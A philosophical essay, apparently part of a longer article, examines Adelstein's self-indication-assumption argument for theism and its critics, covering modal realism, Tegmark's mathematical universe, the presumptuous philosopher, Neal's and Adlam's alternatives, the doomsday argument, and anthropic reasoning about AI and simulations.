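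| Prior for theism | After a Bayes factor of 30 | After a Bayes factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 77% | 99% |
| 1% | 23% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 0.1% |

These figures are for someone certain of both SIA and its extension to infinite populations. If you think there is only a 10% chance that both are right, and would otherwise keep your 1% prior for theism, the weighted average gives theism a probability of about 10%, even with the larger factor.

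### The dispute over the prior

The table helps explain Adelstein's disagreement with Eneasz Brodski, a host of the *Bayesian Conspiracy* podcast. After Adelstein appeared on the show, Brodski wrote an article accusing him of silly mistakes. In his reply, *Eneasz Brodski Makes Silly Mistakes In 'Bentham's Bulldog Makes Silly Mistakes'*, Adelstein says the hosts gave few reasons to doubt that the argument raises the probability of God. He says they mainly thought that God is so improbable to begin with that we should look for another explanation. If you start at a probability of 1 in 100 trillion, Adelstein says, no single argument should convince you. Even a factor of 1,000 would bring you only to 1 in 100 billion.

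Brodski's one objection to the Bayes factor itself is that a natural universe could be infinite, so infinitely many people are equally likely with or without God. Adelstein replies that aleph-null people are not enough, and that a hypothesis can allow something without making it likely. A player could get ten royal flushes in a row in a fair poker game, but anyone who saw this would suspect cheating. Brodski also takes Adelstein to claim infinite evidence for God, but Adelstein claims infinite evidence only for infinitely many people.

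Brodski and Adelstein disagree about the prior because they disagree about goodness. Brodski thinks goodness is a complicated human construction, which would make a being of unlimited goodness complicated too, and therefore improbable. Adelstein thinks goodness is a fundamental feature of reality, so God is a simple hypothesis. He adds that about a third of philosophers agree that goodness is fundamental, so nobody should be more than 90% sure that those philosophers are wrong, and he suggests a prior for theism of perhaps 1%. But to get 1% from a 10% chance that goodness is fundamental, you would have to give theism a 10% probability if goodness is fundamental, and the number of philosophers who agree with him about goodness is not evidence for that second figure.

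A commenter on his reply doubts that the number of people who believe a hypothesis can set a minimum for its prior. A version of Islam could hold that God was certain to give Muhammad the exact words of the Qur'an. Those words would be more than a googol (10^100) times likelier on this hypothesis than on ordinary alternatives. If the number of intelligent believers guaranteed the hypothesis even a one-in-a-billion prior, the text would practically prove it. A hypothesis that specific must start with a minute probability, however many people believe it. Theism is far less specific, and nobody devised it to explain an enormous population, so it deserves a much smaller penalty. But the example suggests that theism's prior should depend on its content rather than on how many people accept it.

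### Modal realism

The 2026 paper is more cautious than Adelstein's posts. He and Wollen first called it *A Presumptuous Proof of Theism* but published it as *A Presumptuous Path to Theism, Modal Realism, or Axiarchism*. They conclude that anyone who accepts SIA should lean towards one of the three views in the title, on each of which there could be an enormous infinity of people. Adelstein says the paper includes much less than his posts do on why the rivals to theism are implausible, and without that material the argument doesn't single out God.

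Modal realism, the view that every possible world exists, automatically gives the largest population. Adelstein's main objection is that it would destroy our confidence in induction. Infinitely many possible worlds match ours up to now and then stop following the same laws a second later. If they all exist, and each contains somebody with exactly your experiences, it is unclear why you should expect your own world to carry on as usual.

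Builes discusses two replies by David Lewis. The first is that the people in those other worlds are irrelevant, since only our universe counts as the actual world. Builes argues instead that you should be indifferent between all existing people who share your evidence, wherever they are. Lewis's second reply is that induction succeeds for infinitely many people and fails for infinitely many, so it isn't clear that you should expect it to fail.

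Builes answers with a case in which one of the infinities is larger. In this case, scientists know the whole history of their universe up to the present and have found a law that fits it perfectly. The law is deterministic, so only one possible universe has both that history and that law. But for every positive number *r*, there is also a possible universe with the same history that ends *r* seconds from now. There are therefore beth-one universes containing scientists with the same evidence, while the universe that obeys the law contains at most aleph-null such scientists. If you are equally likely to be any of these scientists, your chance of being a particular one is zero. Your chance of being in the universe that obeys the law is the sum of at most aleph-null of these zeros, which is also zero. A modal realist would therefore have to give the law zero credence, even after trillions of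 years without an exception.

The addition is unproblematic if the law-abiding universe contains finitely many such scientists. If it contains aleph-null of them, the argument relies on the rule that aleph-null zeros add up to zero, which Builes suggests earlier in the paper that we should give up. The argument is still a serious problem for modal realism, because some law-abiding universes contain only a few such scientists.

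### Tegmark's mathematical universe

The physicist Max Tegmark proposes that every possible mathematical object exists, and that our universe is one of them, consisting of a starting condition and rules for what happens next. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the idea in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. Adelstein agrees that if it were true, there would be as many people as there could be. But he raises the same objection about induction, since some mathematical objects match our universe until a second from now and then fall into chaos.

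Alexander's answer is to weight universes by simplicity. You could give the simplest a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. Most of the weight then falls on universes with short rules. A rule that suddenly changes is longer than one that doesn't, so universes with such rules get less weight.

Adelstein calls this weighting an ad hoc addition to the theory. Alexander replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* that every theory with infinitely many people needs something like it, including Adelstein's. Suppose each world has ten billion people, one of whom is the richest. With infinitely many worlds, there are as many richest people as other people, so counting them would make your chance of being the richest either undefined or one in two. If you also had a one-in-two chance of being the tallest, the ugliest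 and so on, your chance of holding none of ten such titles would be about 1 in 1,000, yet most people hold none.

Alexander seems right that counting cannot supply these probabilities, but his remedy damages Adelstein's argument more than the dispute over Tegmark suggests. If the weights add up to 1 in every infinite theory, a theory with beth-two people has no advantage over one with aleph-null, and SIA no longer favors the largest population. The remedy also has trouble with larger infinities, because a list of weights like 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 covers only aleph-null universes. If there are more, nearly all of them get no weight. And how simple a universe is depends on the language used to describe it. Alexander admits that a perverse programming language could represent the Harry Potter universe by the single digit 1, and that nobody has found a neutral language.

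### Copies of our universe

An atheist could also suppose that whatever started the Big Bang produced an enormous number of copies of our universe. A commenter on the July 2026 post finds this at least as simple as an infinite mind that wants to create people. Adelstein considers it one of the better atheistic proposals, but objects that nothing in standard physics suggests it and that the copies would exist for no reason.

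Some philosophers would add that perfect copies of a universe with no connection between them are one universe counted many times. Another commenter avoids this objection with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary number line with infinitely small and infinitely large quantities. For example, the ordinary path of a particle gives its position at every ordinary time. A hyperreal version of the path also gives its position at times infinitely close to those, and the two versions agree exactly at ordinary times. There are hyperreal number systems of ever larger sizes, too many to form a set. If a version of our universe existed for each system, there would also be too many universes to form a set. They would all seem alike to their inhabitants, but none would be an exact copy of another.

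Adelstein gave his range of 30 to 1,000 in reply to this proposal. The commenter argues that the hypothesis is easy to state mathematically, whereas theism has deep conceptual problems. Even so, someone who had never heard of SIA would have little reason to believe in a separate universe for every hyperreal number system, so the hypothesis should have a very low prior. Whether that prior should be lower than theism's is the same question that divides Adelstein and Brodski.

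### Does theism protect induction?

Adelstein thinks theism avoids the problem because God puts each person in the world that is best for their flourishing, and induction is unlikely to fail in that world. He compares this to his case of infinitely many copies of you each rolling a die, where you can be 5/6 confident that you won't roll a six, no matter how many of the copies roll one.

The comparison works because the die gives each person a definite chance that doesn't come from counting people. It is less clear what chance God gives you of not being badly mistaken. It can't be 100%, because people in our own world hallucinate and die in disasters they had every reason not to expect. If God creates the largest possible number of people and lets one in a billion be badly mistaken, there are as many badly mistaken people as others. A believer therefore also has to rely on a chance rather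 than a count, and theism doesn't determine how large that chance is.

Copies of our universe do somewhat better on this point, since physics gives chances for at least some kinds of error. Adelstein accepts that chancy physics would make each particular person unlikely to be deceived, but objects that infinitely many deceived people would still share your exact experiences. The same is true of copies of you who roll dice and haven't yet looked at the result, and they can still use the usual odds. His objection is stronger when applied to Boltzmann brains. You can't treat being one as an unlucky event in an otherwise normal life, because a Boltzmann brain never had a normal life. God could also choose not to create any.

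God would also have to be selective. A world where the laws of nature fail tomorrow and everyone wakes up in paradise would be well worth creating, but its inhabitants would be wrong to expect those laws to keep holding. If God created every world that is good on the whole, a vast number of people would be in that position. A commenter on Adelstein's longer defence of the argument therefore asks how God chooses which good worlds to leave out. A random choice would require probabilities over a collection too large for any familiar theory of probability.

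The same commenter suggests that atheists may not need protection at all. If counting gives no answer, you don't have to doubt everything, because you could fall back on another principle, such as trusting how things seem until you have a reason not to. Adelstein can hardly insist on counting, since he denies that credences have to come from it.

Finally, the commenter proposes that the best collection of worlds might exist because it is best, without a creator. This is axiarchism, the third view in the paper's title. The philosopher John Leslie defends a version on which divine minds, too many to form a set, exist because it is good that they do. If God would create the best worlds, an impersonal principle of this kind would produce the same worlds, with the same number of people and the same protection for induction.

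Neither the size of the population nor the reliability of induction can then favour theism over axiarchism, so their relative odds don't change. If you initially thought them equally probable, theism can't end up above 50%. A 1% prior in theism can rise to 91%, as it does with a Bayes factor of 1,000, only if axiarchism's prior was no more than about a tenth of theism's, or 0.1%.

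## Whether the conclusion is a reason to reject SIA

You can also run Adelstein's argument in reverse, as a reductio, which rejects a claim because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. If SIA is right, your mere existence is overwhelming evidence about the size of reality. It is absurd that you could learn so much from such a small fact, so SIA is wrong.

The premise that SIA's conclusion is absurd has to be about what the evidence supports, because SIA is a rule for what to believe given what you know, not a claim about how many people there are. Someone who thinks the population is small hasn't refuted SIA, just as a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent hasn't shown that fingerprints are worthless. An objector has to claim that your existence could never justify such confidence in a large population, whatever its actual size.

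### Which conclusion is absurd?

Adelstein draws two conclusions that might seem absurd: that you should be nearly certain that the population is maximal, and that this is evidence for God. The first follows almost from SIA alone, once you extend it to infinite populations and allow that a largest one is possible. The second also requires the claims that God would probably create that many people and that they probably wouldn't exist if naturalism were true. Anyone who finds the second conclusion absurd can reject one of those two claims and keep SIA.

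Having some evidence for God also doesn't seem absurd. Evidence often favours false hypotheses, as when an innocent man's fingerprints are on the murder weapon. An atheist with a low enough prior can accept the evidence and still think God very unlikely. The near-certainty about population is therefore a much more serious basis for the reductio.

That version appears mainly in blog posts and comments. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* attributes it to an unnamed critic, who argues that SIA must be false because it predicts that every possible person exists, and they surely don't. Adelstein answers that modal realists, Tegmark and many theists accept views that may imply that every possible person exists, for reasons unrelated to SIA. This helps show that the conclusion could be true, but not that your existence is enough to establish it. Another reader, who studied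 pure mathematics, told Adelstein that when a method's result is larger than any definite infinity, scientists say that the method has diverged and don't treat the result as an answer.

The critic Brodski comes close to using the conclusion against SIA when he calls the argument a Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises you a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. But by Adelstein's account Brodski accepts SIA, so he isn't offering a reductio. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein replies that Pascal's mugging is a problem about decisions, whereas SIA is about what to believe. Carlsmith takes the worry more seriously, because anyone can increase the number of people in a hypothesis faster than you can lower your credence in it.

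### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom gives the best-known argument of this form, which involves neither infinity nor God. In his thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One says that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. Physical considerations favour neither, so the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely.

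In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) points out that almost no experiment could change the presumptuous philosopher's mind, since experiments go wrong far more often than once in a trillion. Suppose the physicists' experiment has an error rate of one in a million and favours the smaller universe. Her odds for the larger universe fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, so she still concludes that the experiment went wrong.

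The case needs Carlsmith's correction that the extra observers have to be people you might be. Suppose Earth is at the exact centre of a sphere of space, the theories disagree only about how far the sphere extends, and everyone elsewhere can tell they aren't at the centre. You then can't be one of the extra people, so SIA leaves the theories at even odds, but SSA now favours the smaller universe by about a trillion to one because we would make up a larger share of its inhabitants.

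Adelstein and Carlsmith both add that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you give it 50% and would otherwise think the two theories equally likely, you should be 75% confident of the larger universe rather than practically certain. If the experiment favours the smaller one, you should also become less confident in SIA, because that result had a chance of about one in a million under SIA and one in two under the alternative. If you treat SIA like a scientific model, your confidence in it would fall from 50% to about two in a million, and you would believe the physicists.

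That is sensible advice for the philosopher, but it doesn't defend SIA. The reductio is about what SIA implies, and she avoids that implication here only by doubting SIA.

### Other presumptuous people

Adelstein's main reply is that SSA is presumptuous too. In his example, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all much like us. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because if so many people had come before us, we would be very unlikely to live this late. SSA favors 100 billion earlier people over one quadrillion by a factor of about 10,000. SIA doesn't count against the finding, because you know that you aren't prehistoric.

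Neal gives a similar case. You live in a village of about 100 people high in the Himalayas, and visitors tell you that nobody lives higher up. From what they say, the world's population could equally well be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, you should favour a few million by about 1,000 to 1, because you are less likely to be among the highest 100 people if the population is larger.

Adelstein also defends the presumptuous philosopher directly, arguing that she reasons the same way as the person in his egg example, whom he calls the presumptuous hatcher. The defence depends on the egg example, which assumes a fixed stock of possible people.

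Carlsmith gives a better reason for accepting the philosopher's conclusion. If you answer 1/3 for heads in Sleeping Beauty, where tails means two wakings, you think tails is twice as likely as heads. If tails means a trillion wakings, the same reasoning makes it a trillion times as likely, and there is no number in between at which the reasoning obviously fails. The presumptuous philosopher reasons the same way, with people in place of wakings and a pair of theories in place of the coin.

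Carlsmith compares the presumptuous philosopher to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Philosophers determined to avoid that conclusion have ended up with views that seem even stranger. He suspects that the presumptuous philosopher is also a "good bullet", an unpleasant result worth accepting for the sake of a simple theory, but he doesn't go as far as accepting it.

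We know a fair coin's chance of landing heads, but we don't know the prior probability of a universe. Neal imagines one theory on which space is shaped like a sphere and another on which it is shaped like a doughnut with a trillion times the volume. The physicist Ken Olum has suggested giving each theory a prior inversely proportional to the size of its universe, which would exactly cancel the extra weight SIA gives to the larger universe. Neal finds this contrived, but thinks giving the two theories equal priors is just as arbitrary. The trillion-to-one figure is therefore less secure than the corresponding figure for Sleeping Beauty.

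Neal also thinks the philosopher would be right if the theories disagreed about how crowded the universe is rather than how big it is. Suppose that on one theory Earth-like planets can form around any star, and on another they can form only in a narrow band containing 1% of the stars. We don't yet know whether the Sun is in the band. SIA favours the first theory by 100 to 1. Imagine that small groups of intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in the Sun discover that Earth has people, which is 100 times more likely on the first theory. They reach SIA's answer by ordinary reasoning, and since they have the same data as us, it is hard to see why we should disagree.

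This defence doesn't extend to Bostrom's case, as Neal accepts. A larger universe doesn't make any particular star more likely to have people around it, so the beings in the Sun would learn nothing about the universe's size from finding us. Adelstein's argument also concerns the total number of people, so the example of the beings in the Sun doesn't support it either.

### Rejecting both SIA and SSA

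Showing that SSA is worse than SIA answers the reductio only if they are the only options. Adelstein tries to rule out other options by arguing that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument or break the rules of probability. Neal rejects both SIA and SSA, and his alternative doesn't require him to do either of those things.

He calls it full non-indexical conditioning. You take account of everything you remember, down to the most trivial detail, but you treat it only as evidence that *someone* has those memories, not that you do. Suppose each of *N* people has the same tiny chance *p* of having exactly your memories, independently of the others. Then

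probability that someone has your memories = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The probability that someone has your memories is roughly *N* × *p* as long as it is small, so multiplying the number of people by a trillion multiplies that probability by about a trillion. Neal's method therefore agrees with SIA in ordinary cases, including the presumptuous philosopher case.

Neal's method stops agreeing with SIA when the population is so large that someone almost certainly has your memories, because adding more people then makes little difference. Neal estimates that there are about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of human memories, while even a generous count of the people in the observable universe is only 10^42. His method therefore strongly favors an infinite universe over one the size of what we can see, but only by a finite factor. It gives no reason to favor beth-two people over aleph-null, so it doesn't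 favor any universe God could create over an atheist's infinite one.

The method also blocks the doomsday argument. Your memories include roughly where you come in the order of births, and the chance that someone with that rank has those memories doesn't depend on how many people are born later.

Neal's view has problems of its own. If Jon and Jack have exactly the same experiences, someone has them whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If each of them notices enough random details, it falls to about 1/3. Neal thinks perfectly matching experiences are arguably impossible, but it is still odd for the probability to depend on whether two people's experiences match. The problem is worse in an infinite universe because someone has your memories whichever theory is true, so no observation can favour one theory over another. Neal proposes ignoring infinity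 for now.

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) rejects more than SIA. If you wake without knowing the time, your sleep habits make some times more likely than others. But if someone makes a perfect duplicate of Dr Evil, no physical process places you in one body rather than the other. Adlam argues that any credence in being Dr Evil, including one half, is therefore rationally permitted.

Her paper sets aside cases like Sleeping Beauty, which mix this kind of uncertainty with uncertainty about a coin. But the view casts doubt on the first step of Elga's argument, that given tails you should be equally confident of being Jon and of being Jack. If you may instead be certain that you are Jon, the rest of his argument gives heads a probability of 1/2.

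Adelstein would reply that, in that case, learning who you are has to change your credence about the coin. Adlam denies that the odds you would give after learning who you are determine the odds you should give beforehand, because learning it puts you in a different situation. Her view has a consequence that is hard to accept. If 999 of the 1,000 people with your experiences are flesh and blood and one is a computer simulation, she holds that you needn't be confident that you aren't the simulation.

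So "the rivals are worse" is only a partial answer to the reductio. It works better for coin tosses and finite populations, where Neal's method usually agrees with SIA and Adlam's gives up a great deal to avoid it, but poorly for the largest infinities, where you can refuse to follow SIA without accepting SSA.

### What becomes of the doomsday argument?

In a finite world, SIA blocks the doomsday argument because a long future contains more people you could be, which offsets how unlikely your early birth would be. If you accept SIA without restriction, you become certain that there are infinitely many people. Infinitely many of them will share your birth rank and your evidence, whether civilisations like ours tend to die young or last for ages. Since these two infinities are the same size, SIA doesn't favour an early end. But Wall objects that comparing infinities in this way destroys our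 confidence in induction.

Adelstein himself relies on equal infinities to answer a different doomsday argument. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that something must prevent most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space, and that SIA suggests it happens after our stage of development. Suppose that an early obstacle would let ten civilisations reach our stage, all of which survive, while a late one would let 10,000 reach it and then destroy all but ten. SIA favours the late obstacle by 1,000 to 1, in which case we would probably be destroyed. Adelstein mentions AI that wipes out its makers as a possible late obstacle. He replies that in an infinite universe the number of people is the same either way. But SIA cancelled the original doomsday argument by favouring a long human future over a short one, and if the numbers are the same, it no longer does so.

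Limiting SIA to finite populations does not change its answer for anyone certain that the universe is finite. Someone who gives even a small credence to an infinite universe has to decide how the limited rule compares it with a finite one. Adelstein's version of Sleeping Beauty shows what follows if the rule favours neither. Someone plays poker at the end of the first day. If the game produces ten royal flushes in a row, Beauty never wakes again, and otherwise she wakes on infinitely many days. On learning that it is the first day, she should become certain that the ten royal flushes will occur, because if she were going to wake on infinitely many days, the probability that today was the first would have been zero.

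She could refuse to say how likely the first day was, since infinitely many days can't all have the same positive probability. Or the rule could favour infinite populations over finite ones but ignore differences between infinities. This second option blocks Adelstein's argument for God, but it makes anyone with some credence in an infinite universe certain that she lives in one, and it gives her no reason to favour one infinite universe over another.

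Setting the limit at a large finite number doesn't help. Suppose a googol people exist and a coin toss will create another googol if it lands heads, but your rule ignores any population beyond the first googol. You start at even odds. When you learn that you are one of the first googol, your rule implies that tails is twice as likely as heads, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet.

A finite limit therefore needs a supplement such as Gunter's measure of density. In an infinite universe where civilisations are equally common on both hypotheses, each region contains about as many people with your birth rank whether civilisations last or not. Your rank then gives you no reason to expect an early end. This reasoning works only where density has a definite value.

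The consequences of dropping SIA depend on what replaces it. Under SSA, the doomsday argument returns, and its strength varies with facts that seem irrelevant. Neal calculates that discovering another 100 billion people in ancient China could double your odds that humanity will colonise the galaxy, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. His own method blocks the argument in finite worlds, and so does Adlam's view, because the argument needs a fixed chance that you would be born this early.

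### Artificial intelligence and simulations

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Some people argue that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. One objection is that however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who asks about it must live where it did. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this objection could lose some or all of its force, depending on which theory of anthropic reasoning is right.

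Suppose intelligence evolves on either one Earth-like planet in a thousand or one in a billion. SIA favours the first hypothesis by a million to one. SSA favours neither, provided the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere under both. The hypotheses differ in how crowded the universe is, not in how large it is, so a finite version of SIA is enough to favour the first, and Neal's example of beings in the Sun supports that answer.

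Neal's method gives a similar answer, but he shows that the absence of aliens weakens that result. If intelligence evolved easily, another species might have reached Earth before we appeared. In his model, the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular starts at about 11% on average. Your existence raises it to about 14% if civilisations never interfere with each other, and leaves it at about 11% if they are likely to interfere.

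Whichever rule is right, evolution now provides only indirect evidence about how hard AI is to build. Researchers can test existing AI systems and measure how fast they improve, which is stronger evidence than any inference from our own existence.

Simulation arguments depend less on SIA. According to the usual one, if most people with your experiences are computer simulations, you are probably one too. This only requires you to think you are equally likely to be any of them. SIA adds a reason to believe there are many such simulations, and Carlsmith raises the possibility that it would make you almost certain that a very powerful civilisation is devoting nearly all its resources to simulating people like you. Replacing SIA with SSA removes that extra reason but does not affect the usual argument. Adlam's view undermines the usual argument as well, because it implies that you could reasonably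 believe you weren't simulated even if you knew that most people with your experiences were.
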